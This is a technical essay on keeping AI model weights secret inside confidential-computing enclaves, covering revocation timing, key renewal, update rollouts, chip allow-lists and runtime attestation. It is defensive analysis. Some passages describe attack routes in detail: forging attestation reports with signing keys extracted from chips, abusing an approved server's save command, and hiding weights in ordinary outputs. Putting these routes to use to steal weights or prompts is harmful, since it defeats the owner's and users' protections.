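| Situation | a | c | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta decides just after publishing a list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 h |
| Meta decides just before the next list | 3 h | 0 | 0 | 21 h |
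| The clock is slow and the last session is long | 1 h | 10 min | 1 h | 24 h 10 min |

These figures assume that the next list names the image. Each further list that leaves it out gives the host three more hours. The figures also assume that the host can't change the phone's clock, which is reasonable because the host has no access to the phone.

The enclaves need a reliable clock too, because the orchestrator checks expiry dates when it connects to the enclaves that run the models. Meta uses a feature of AMD's processors that counts elapsed time without interference from the host. At boot, the enclave gets an authenticated time over the network, and it adds the elapsed time to that. The orchestrator also compares its own time with the phone's and uses the later one, so a slow clock on only one side can't make an expired list appear valid.

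Even an honest host may be slower than the three-hour schedule suggests. In the same white paper, Meta says it refreshes the revocation lists daily. If this means that enclaves load a new list only once a day, a phone could receive one that is almost a day old.

Meta could shorten the signature's life, but then an interruption at Cloudflare would do more harm. With a 24-hour life, seven lists in a row can fail to appear and the eighth will still arrive as the old signature expires. With a six-hour life, only one could fail. A day seems a sensible compromise for a service with so many users, and it is far shorter than Intel's default of one year.

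### Taking back a key

Phones check WhatsApp's enclaves at every connection, so an image soon stops receiving messages once its approval is withdrawn. If a key service releases the model key only at startup, a running enclave keeps the key until it shuts down, even if its approval has been withdrawn.

The Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's specification for joint approval, deals with out-of-date approvals through renewable authorisation. As Imran Siddique explains for the Agentic AI Foundation, the enclave has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key from its memory. With a 24-hour interval, an enclave can keep serving the model for at most a day after the owner withdraws its image.

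The interval also determines how long the model can run while the key service is down. Suppose the enclave tries to renew every hour and each renewal lasts 24 hours. The bank can lose its connection for 23 hours and still run the model. If each renewal lasts two hours, a withdrawal takes effect much sooner, but an outage of little more than an hour could stop the bank's service.

Renewal needs a clock that the host can't slow down, or the permission would never run out. Siddique also warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove the key is gone from memory, since copies may remain elsewhere. The enclave's own software wipes the key, so a thief who has already broken in can skip that step or copy the key beforehand. Renewable authorisation therefore shortens the time in which a thief can attack a withdrawn image, but can't undo a successful attack.

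Restarting an enclave is simpler, because the restart erases its memory and it has to pass the current checks to get the key again. Meta regularly reboots all of its enclaves. If the bank restarted its enclave every Sunday, a withdrawn image would keep the key for at most a week. But the bank's administrator controls the restarts, so the model owner can't rely on them if the administrator is the thief. An enclave that enforces its own time limit doesn't need the administrator's help.

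If somebody may have stolen the data key, the owner can encrypt the weights again under a new one. How much this achieves depends on what the thief has:

| What the thief has | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|
| The encrypted file only | Destroy the old wrapping key and restart the enclaves, so that nobody can obtain the old data key later |
| The data key only | Delete every copy encrypted under it before the thief gets one |
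| Both, or the plain weights | Nothing that would recover the secret |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves could take an encrypted file and store it until they can decrypt it, perhaps after a break-in at the key service. Destroying the old wrapping key protects the file against that break-in, but not against a future advance in code-breaking.

Replacing the file at a customer's site takes time. For one terabyte of weights on a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes

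8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. The enclave also has to load the new file with the new key. This is quite manageable after a serious incident, but few owners would want to do it after every weekly release.

### An update that stops the model

Withdrawing approvals quickly protects the weights but makes mistakes more serious. The most common mistake is probably installing an update before anyone has approved the new measurements.

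Suppose the bank runs its enclave on an Intel server, and the model owner lists the exact hash of the TDX module. On Friday at 22:00, an administrator installs the module that fixes the February 2026 flaws and restarts the machine. When the enclave requests the model key, its evidence contains the new module's hash, which isn't on the list, so the key service doesn't release the key. Installing the security fix promptly leaves the bank without its model for 60 hours if the model owner's staff don't approve the new hash until Monday at 10:00.

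NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires the responsible parties to record and approve new measurements before production keys become available again. Measurements change with the boot loader, the kernel and its start-up files, drivers, the inference server, and any configuration that the policy covers. The number of virtual processors can also matter, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a launch to fail if that number differs from the approved build.

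The person who makes a change may not know that it affects whether the key is released. In NVIDIA's design for containers, the bank's platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software both control parts that the enclave's evidence covers. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changing these parts can alter the key-release decision, so the operator and the supplier need to tell the model owner before they update them.

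With two or more servers, the bank and the model owner can install the new module without interrupting the service:

1. The bank tells the model owner which version it plans to install. The owner gets the module from Intel and computes its hash on a trusted machine.
2. The bank installs the module on a test server. The enclave there requests a sample key that protects nothing, under a policy that accepts the new hash.
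3. The owner adds the new hash to the production list and leaves the old one in place.
4. The bank moves traffic away from one production server, updates it, and confirms that its enclave receives the model key.
5. The bank returns traffic to that server and updates the others one at a time.
6. The owner removes the old hash, and both parties confirm that a server with the old module no longer gets the key.

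The sample key in step 2 comes from NVIDIA's acceptance tests. Contrast supports the overlap in step 3 because its manifest can list several sets of reference values. Meta follows a similar order when it updates WhatsApp's enclaves. It starts enclaves with the new software, sends new traffic to them, and then shuts down the old ones.

During the overlap, a thief can still use the old module. If the bank takes from Monday to Thursday to update its servers, the flaw stays usable for three extra days. This delay is acceptable for most updates, but not if somebody is already exploiting the flaw.

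The owner can often shorten the overlap without causing an outage. If the key service releases the key only at startup, removing the old hash prevents new enclaves from starting on the old module but doesn't affect those already running. The owner could remove the hash as soon as one updated server has received the key in step 4. The remaining risk is that an old server crashes and can't restart until the bank updates it.

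Renewable authorisation changes this, because the running enclaves would fail at their next renewal. The owner then has to wait until every server has moved, or accept that some will stop.

On AMD machines, the owner usually doesn't have to approve new processor firmware, since a higher version already meets the minimum. The bank should test the new firmware, commit to it on every server, and only then tell the owner to raise the minimum. If the owner raises it to 24 while a server is running version 24 provisionally, Contrast will refuse that server because it has committed only to version 23. Once it commits, the bank can't go back to the old firmware, so it has to find any serious problem during the test.

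A bank with only one server can't avoid an interruption, but if the new hash is approved beforehand, the interruption lasts only as long as the restart. The model owner and the bank should also agree on who can approve an urgent change at a weekend.

Outages can also begin without any update. NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail if the certificates or revocation data the verifier needs are missing or expired. A bank that keeps its servers off the internet therefore has to bring in fresh copies on a schedule. If the verifier accepted expired data to avoid an outage, the host could withhold new data indefinitely.

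When a flaw becomes public with no fix available, no order of steps will keep the service both safe and running. Meta says that if such a flaw weakens its privacy guarantees, it will consider switching off Private Processing and the features that depend on it. NVIDIA's instructions for operators also cover an emergency stop to key release. NVIDIA expects that if an enclave restarts after the model owner disables its key, the enclave will fail rather than run with old access, so the owner should test the stop before an emergency.

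### Credentials that survive an update

So far, every party that relies on the enclave has had to learn about each new measurement. This is reasonable for the model owner's key service, but the enclave may also connect to other systems, such as the bank's customer database. The people who run that database don't want to change its settings every time somebody updates a kernel, and regulators may require a review of each change.

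*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, 2026), an early draft for the IETF, proposes to spare them this work with an intermediary called a credential broker. The enclave sends its evidence to the broker, which has a verifier check it. If the result is acceptable, the broker gives the enclave a kind of credential that the database already accepts, such as a certificate or an access token. After an update, only the broker and its verifier need the new reference values. The enclave passes the new check and gets a credential for the same identity, so nothing changes for the database.

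The broker can issue a new certificate to each enclave or hand out an existing certificate or token. If it hands out an existing certificate, several enclaves may share one private key. Novak calls this unorthodox but defends it for services that have to start hundreds of enclaves quickly, because an outside issuer might mistake so many requests for an attack. To limit the risk, the broker can encrypt the private key so that only the enclave's virtual security chip can decrypt it. The chip then signs on the program's behalf, and the program never has access to the key.

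Stable credentials also hide changes that the database's owner might want to know about. Suppose the broker issues certificates that last 30 days, and the model owner withdraws an image one day after an enclave running it receives its certificate. The enclave can keep using the database for another 29 days, unless the broker revokes the certificate and the database checks for revocation. Certificates that last a few hours would reduce this exposure, but the enclave would then need the broker to be available several times a day. If several enclaves share a certificate, revoking it also cuts off enclaves whose images are still approved.

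A credential may also contain facts that stop being true while the enclave runs. Novak's example is an enclave that moves from Germany to France without stopping. A credential that gives its region as Europe is still correct, but one that gives its country as Germany is not.

Contrast applies a similar idea to the secrets that a program uses, for example to encrypt its disk. It derives each secret from a central random value and a fixed name for the program. Because the secret doesn't depend on the measurement, the owner can approve a new version of the program that can still read the old version's data. But a secret stolen from the old version will also decrypt anything that the new version encrypts with it. After a break-in, the owner has to change the name so that the program gets a different secret, and then re-encrypt the data with that secret.

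## When every value matches and the secret is still exposed

Suppose the model owner's list is short and current, only the right people can edit it, and the key service checks every field. The bank's server requests the model key, every value matches, and the owner concludes that the weights are safe. That conclusion needs seven premises:

1. An uncompromised chip signed the report.
2. The chip is where its operator says it is, and nobody there is tampering with it.
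3. The approved values cover every input that can change what the enclave does.
4. The approvals are up to date.
5. Nobody has misused their control of the list or the key service.
6. The approved program keeps the secret.
7. The enclave is still in the state it was in when it started.

Better lists, and stricter control over who edits them, can deal with unmeasured inputs, old approvals and dishonest administrators. But no list of software can show that the chip is sound and in a safe place, that the approved program is harmless, or that nobody has broken into the program since it started.

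### Signing keys outside their chips

The verifier accepts the rest of the report because it carries the chip's signature. A thief who has extracted a chip's signing key can use an ordinary computer to sign a report containing the approved measurement, the latest nonce and the thief's own public key. The key service would then encrypt the model key to the thief's public key. Keeping the approved measurement secret would hardly help, because the bank has the approved image and can compute its hash.

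Researchers have published physical attacks that extracted signing keys from current server processors. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of recent physical attacks at under $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers behind one of these attacks, TEE.fail, said it works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. They also used it to break GPU attestation, which relies on the enclave on the main processor.

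A stolen chip secret can remain useful for years. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) report in *AMD SEV-SNP* that researchers extracted the root secret from first-generation SNP chips and could then forge those chips' reports. An AMD chip derives its signing key for each patch level from such a secret, so raising the minimum patch level presumably wouldn't shut out a thief who has it. Trail of Bits noted in its WhatsApp audit that signing keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online. AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips.

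Checking for revoked certificates helps only if the chip maker knows about a theft and acts on it. As Help Net Security points out in its article on the Weight Custody Manifest, you can't tell from a valid signature whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker has already extracted.

### What the chip makers exclude

AMD and Intel both responded to this research by saying that their enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore plans no mitigations.

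Intel says in *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* that attackers with physical access can reach the signing keys of SGX enclaves. It says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against these attackers and no protection from altered or replayed data. Some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that can add protection against some of these attacks. Intel kept its position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers extended their work to newer Xeon generations.

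NVIDIA also says its reference design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Meta reports that the NVIDIA Hopper GPUs it uses for WhatsApp do not encrypt their memory or the links between them. To protect the links, Meta relies partly on their high speed and on the current lack of commercial equipment for reading them, which could change.

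Asad and colleagues defend excluding physical attacks. A cloud company usually runs the host software and houses the machines. SEV-SNP's design treats the host software as hostile but assumes the company will not attack the hardware. This distinction makes some sense because many employees may be able to log in to a host, but few could take a server apart in a guarded building without somebody noticing.

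Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, quotes the opposite view from a security veteran named Moore, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point." Moore is right about weights on a customer's premises. The bank's administrator can open the server in the basement, and the chip makers don't promise to protect the weights from that person.

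### Approving chips as well as software

Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. It adds that the owners of those platforms can identify the certificates they hold, to show which machines they control. A model owner can use such identities to approve particular chips. If c is the identity of the chip that signed the report and C is the set of permitted chips, the acceptance rule gains one more condition:

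c ∈ C

A signing key stolen from any other chip is then useless. Suppose there are two million chips in use, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year that somebody extracts its key, independently of the others. For N acceptable chips and a chance p for each, the chance that a thief has at least one usable key is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Without a list, N is two million and the result is about 86%. With a list of 20 chips, it is about 0.002%. The second figure is too low for the bank, because someone who wanted this model would target the 20 listed chips. The list protects the owner from thefts elsewhere but not from a determined customer.

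WhatsApp's app had no such condition when Trail of Bits audited it. In finding TOB-WAPI-10, which it rated high severity, the firm described how Meta engineers could have exploited this by setting up a computer with a leaked signing key inside Meta's network. Phones would have accepted that computer and sent it private messages, regardless of who had owned the chip.

Trail of Bits recommended that Meta either create an authority that certifies each host or put a list of permitted chips in the app. Meta would have to update that list whenever it added servers. An authority could certify new servers immediately, but whoever controlled it could also admit a bad chip. Trail of Bits also warned that the app must read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate rather than rely on the number in the report. A forger can presumably write any number there, just as compromised firmware could report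 any patch level.

Contrast has lists of permitted chips for both Intel and AMD. According to Edgeless Systems, it compares Intel identities with a field in Intel's certificate, and AMD identities with the number in the signed report. An owner with AMD machines should therefore confirm that the software also compares that number with the certificate.

Someone has to collect the identities in person, because a remote connection could lead to a different machine. On Intel hardware, the owner's engineer runs Intel's identification tool at the machine, requests the chip's certificate from Intel, checks that it chains to Intel's root key, and reads the identity from it. This is easiest before the owner ships the server, but replacing a processor later would require another visit.

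Meta instead logs its chips' certificates with Cloudflare, which should let researchers notice a publicly leaked key but not one stolen secretly. Meta considers this sufficient for now, and says a future design will let others verify its hosts cryptographically.

The log also can't protect a permitted chip from someone with physical access to it. According to Wombatech, Meta says its protections would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating WhatsApp's servers. Meta did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from an AMD enclave. Trail of Bits therefore advised Meta to guard the machines physically and have outside parties check those controls.

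### Proving which building a chip is in

An operator could move a permitted server from a guarded room to a laboratory, and its reports would look the same. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a signature from the data centre's owner. In their design, the host has a security chip with a certificate from the cloud provider. This chip and the enclave's processor both record measurements of the enclave's boot, and the verifier checks that the two records agree. If they do, the enclave is running on a machine the provider vouches for.

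Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google Cloud's Intel TDX machines. It doesn't yet work on AMD's, which lack comparable registers for measurements made after launch.

The verifier now has to trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings and to certify only the machines inside them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue by tampering with a server than it could gain. Their argument is plausible when the provider has no stake in the secret, as when a start-up runs a chatbot on Google's machines and a user distrusts the start-up. It is much less reassuring when the distrusted party owns the building, as the bank and Meta do. At the bank, the model owner would need locks, seals and inspections, and a contract that allows them.

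### An approved server that exports the weights

Now suppose that the chip is sound and nobody tampers with it. The inference server on the owner's list has a command for saving a loaded model to disk, which its developers use after adjusting a model. The reviewers did not worry about this command because it was documented and they were looking for hidden functions.

1. The bank starts the approved image, and the key service releases the model key.
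2. The server decrypts the weights.
3. The bank's administrator sends the save command and names a disk that the bank controls.
4. The server writes the plain weights to that disk.

The administrator has not broken into anything, and every measurement is correct before and after the theft. The owner can remove the command, but must also take the old image's hash off the list.

NVIDIA's list of what its design doesn't protect against includes several problems of this kind. The table leaves out compromised administrators.

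| Not protected against | Secret at risk | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious guest image from the model provider | Prompts | Source review and a build that the bank can reproduce |
| Vulnerable inference code | Weights and prompts | Fewer functions, and quick security updates |
| An application that logs prompts or answers | Prompts | Agreed logging rules, and tests that look for violations |
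| Side channels | Weights and prompts | Software designed to resist them |
| Physical attack | Weights and prompts | Guarded rooms and permitted chips |

WhatsApp's audit includes milder examples. In TOB-WAPI-5, Trail of Bits found that the app could write an enclave's answer into its own logs when a request failed or came back malformed. Meta's specification set retention periods of 30 days for some of this data and 90 days for the rest. Because this leak was on the phone, even a flawless enclave would not have prevented it. Meta replied that it relies on code review and minimal logging. Trail of Bits also lists unpatched encryption libraries with known flaws, and a risk that the step that splits text into pieces for the model could leak user data through a side channel. It rated both as informational.

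An owner can limit where an enclave sends data, but the enclave must be able to send answers somewhere. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a system in which a signed manifest declares every output channel and the enclave blocks all others. The system does not restrict what a program sends through an allowed channel, so malicious code could hide the weights in ordinary answers.

A limit on the rate of output would at least slow this down. If the server can send 10,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text) at 4 bytes each, one terabyte of weights takes

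10¹² bytes / 40,000 bytes per second = 25 million seconds

or about 290 days. By contrast, the save command could send the same weights over a one-gigabit connection in about 2.2 hours. The limit is useless for prompts, because a page of private text fits into a fraction of a second's output.

### Checking again while the model runs

Even a well-written server may have a flaw that an attacker exploits after launch. The launch measurement stays correct because it describes the software that the machine loaded. *PS-UIE* (2026) reports that existing runtime checks for enclaves cover the kernel but not ordinary programs.

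The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues proposes to repeat attestation for as long as the enclave runs. It divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What it examines | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The chip's signed report, firmware versions and debugging status, and the GPU's report if required | Pass or fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of containers, programs and model files | Pass or fail |
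| Runtime | Kernel structures in memory, newly started programs, outgoing connections | Pass, alert or fail |

The image checks happen at boot and when containers start or change. The runtime checks repeat, by default every 60 seconds. A failure in any layer fails the whole machine. An alert leaves the machine's access in place but notifies the organisation that relies on the machine.

Spina and colleagues separate the program that gathers evidence from the one that appraises it. Both normally stay within the enclave's protection, and only a signed verdict leaves. The raw evidence can reveal private details of the running software, and checking the kernel may involve gigabytes of memory, too much to send out every minute. The appraiser can also run at a higher privilege level than the software it checks, so that an attacker who controls the kernel can't simply rewrite the verdict. The gatherer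 needs similar protection, or the attacker could give the appraiser false evidence. *PS-UIE* likewise recommends that a more privileged component both measure and enforce.

Suppose a thief loads an unapproved module into the kernel of the bank's enclave:

1. At the next check, the gatherer lists the loaded modules.
2. The appraiser finds one that is not on its list and issues a failure.
3. A publishing program signs the verdict and sends it out with a number that increases each time, so nobody can replay an old pass.
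4. The organisation relying on the enclave cuts off its access to the key service.
5. The bank has to start a replacement, which must pass every check before it receives a key.

If the thief blocks the reports instead, the recommended rule is to treat the machine as failed after two intervals (120 seconds) without a report. When the secret is the model weights, the model owner should receive the verdicts, since the bank may be the thief.

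### What a failed check can take back

Once an enclave has the model key in memory, a thief can copy those few dozen bytes long before the next check. Spina and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that revoking an enclave's keys makes it "effectively" inert.

The enclave could erase the data key as soon as it has loaded the weights. A thief who broke in later would find the plain weights but not the key, and would have to copy them in bulk. On a one-gigabit connection, 60 seconds is enough for

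60 × 10⁹ bits / 8 = 7.5 × 10⁹ bytes

or 7.5 gigabytes, which is 0.75% of a one-terabyte model. A check that reliably detected the break-in and closed the connection could therefore prevent most of the theft. Merely refusing future keys would not, because the thief could continue copying.

The benefit of repeated checks is clearer for prompts, which keep arriving. If an enclave receives five prompts a second and users' programs stop sending them after a failed check, a 60-second gap between checks exposes about 300 prompts. Without repeated checks, the thief could keep reading prompts until someone noticed or restarted the machine.

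Detection is far from certain, however. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker can stay within expected behaviour, and that the runtime checks don't inspect what programs send over permitted connections. The save command would pass all three layers if saving models were part of that expected behaviour. An attacker could also change a single value in memory, such as a user's administrator status, without running new code. A stolen signing key defeats the platform layer's minute-by-minute checks as easily as the one at launch. The draft relies on the cloud provider's guards to prevent physical attacks.

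The owner also has to approve the code of the gatherer, appraiser and publisher, each of which needs its own reference values. Some of them can read much of the enclave's memory, so a flaw in one could expose the secrets it was supposed to protect. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured appraiser could sign false passes with full authority, and they recommend measuring its settings too. Somebody then has to approve those settings, including the lists of expected programs and connections.

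Frequent checks can also raise false alarms. A server checked every minute is checked 525,600 times a year. If one check in a million failed by mistake, a single server would have a false failure about once every two years, and a fleet of 20 servers would have about ten a year. Under the default interval, a network interruption of just over two minutes would also count as a failure.

The draft lets operators begin with alerts while they learn what normal behaviour looks like, which seems wise for the behavioural checks. It lists an open-source reference implementation as future work, so it has no measurements of how often such a system detects real break-ins or stops uncompromised servers.
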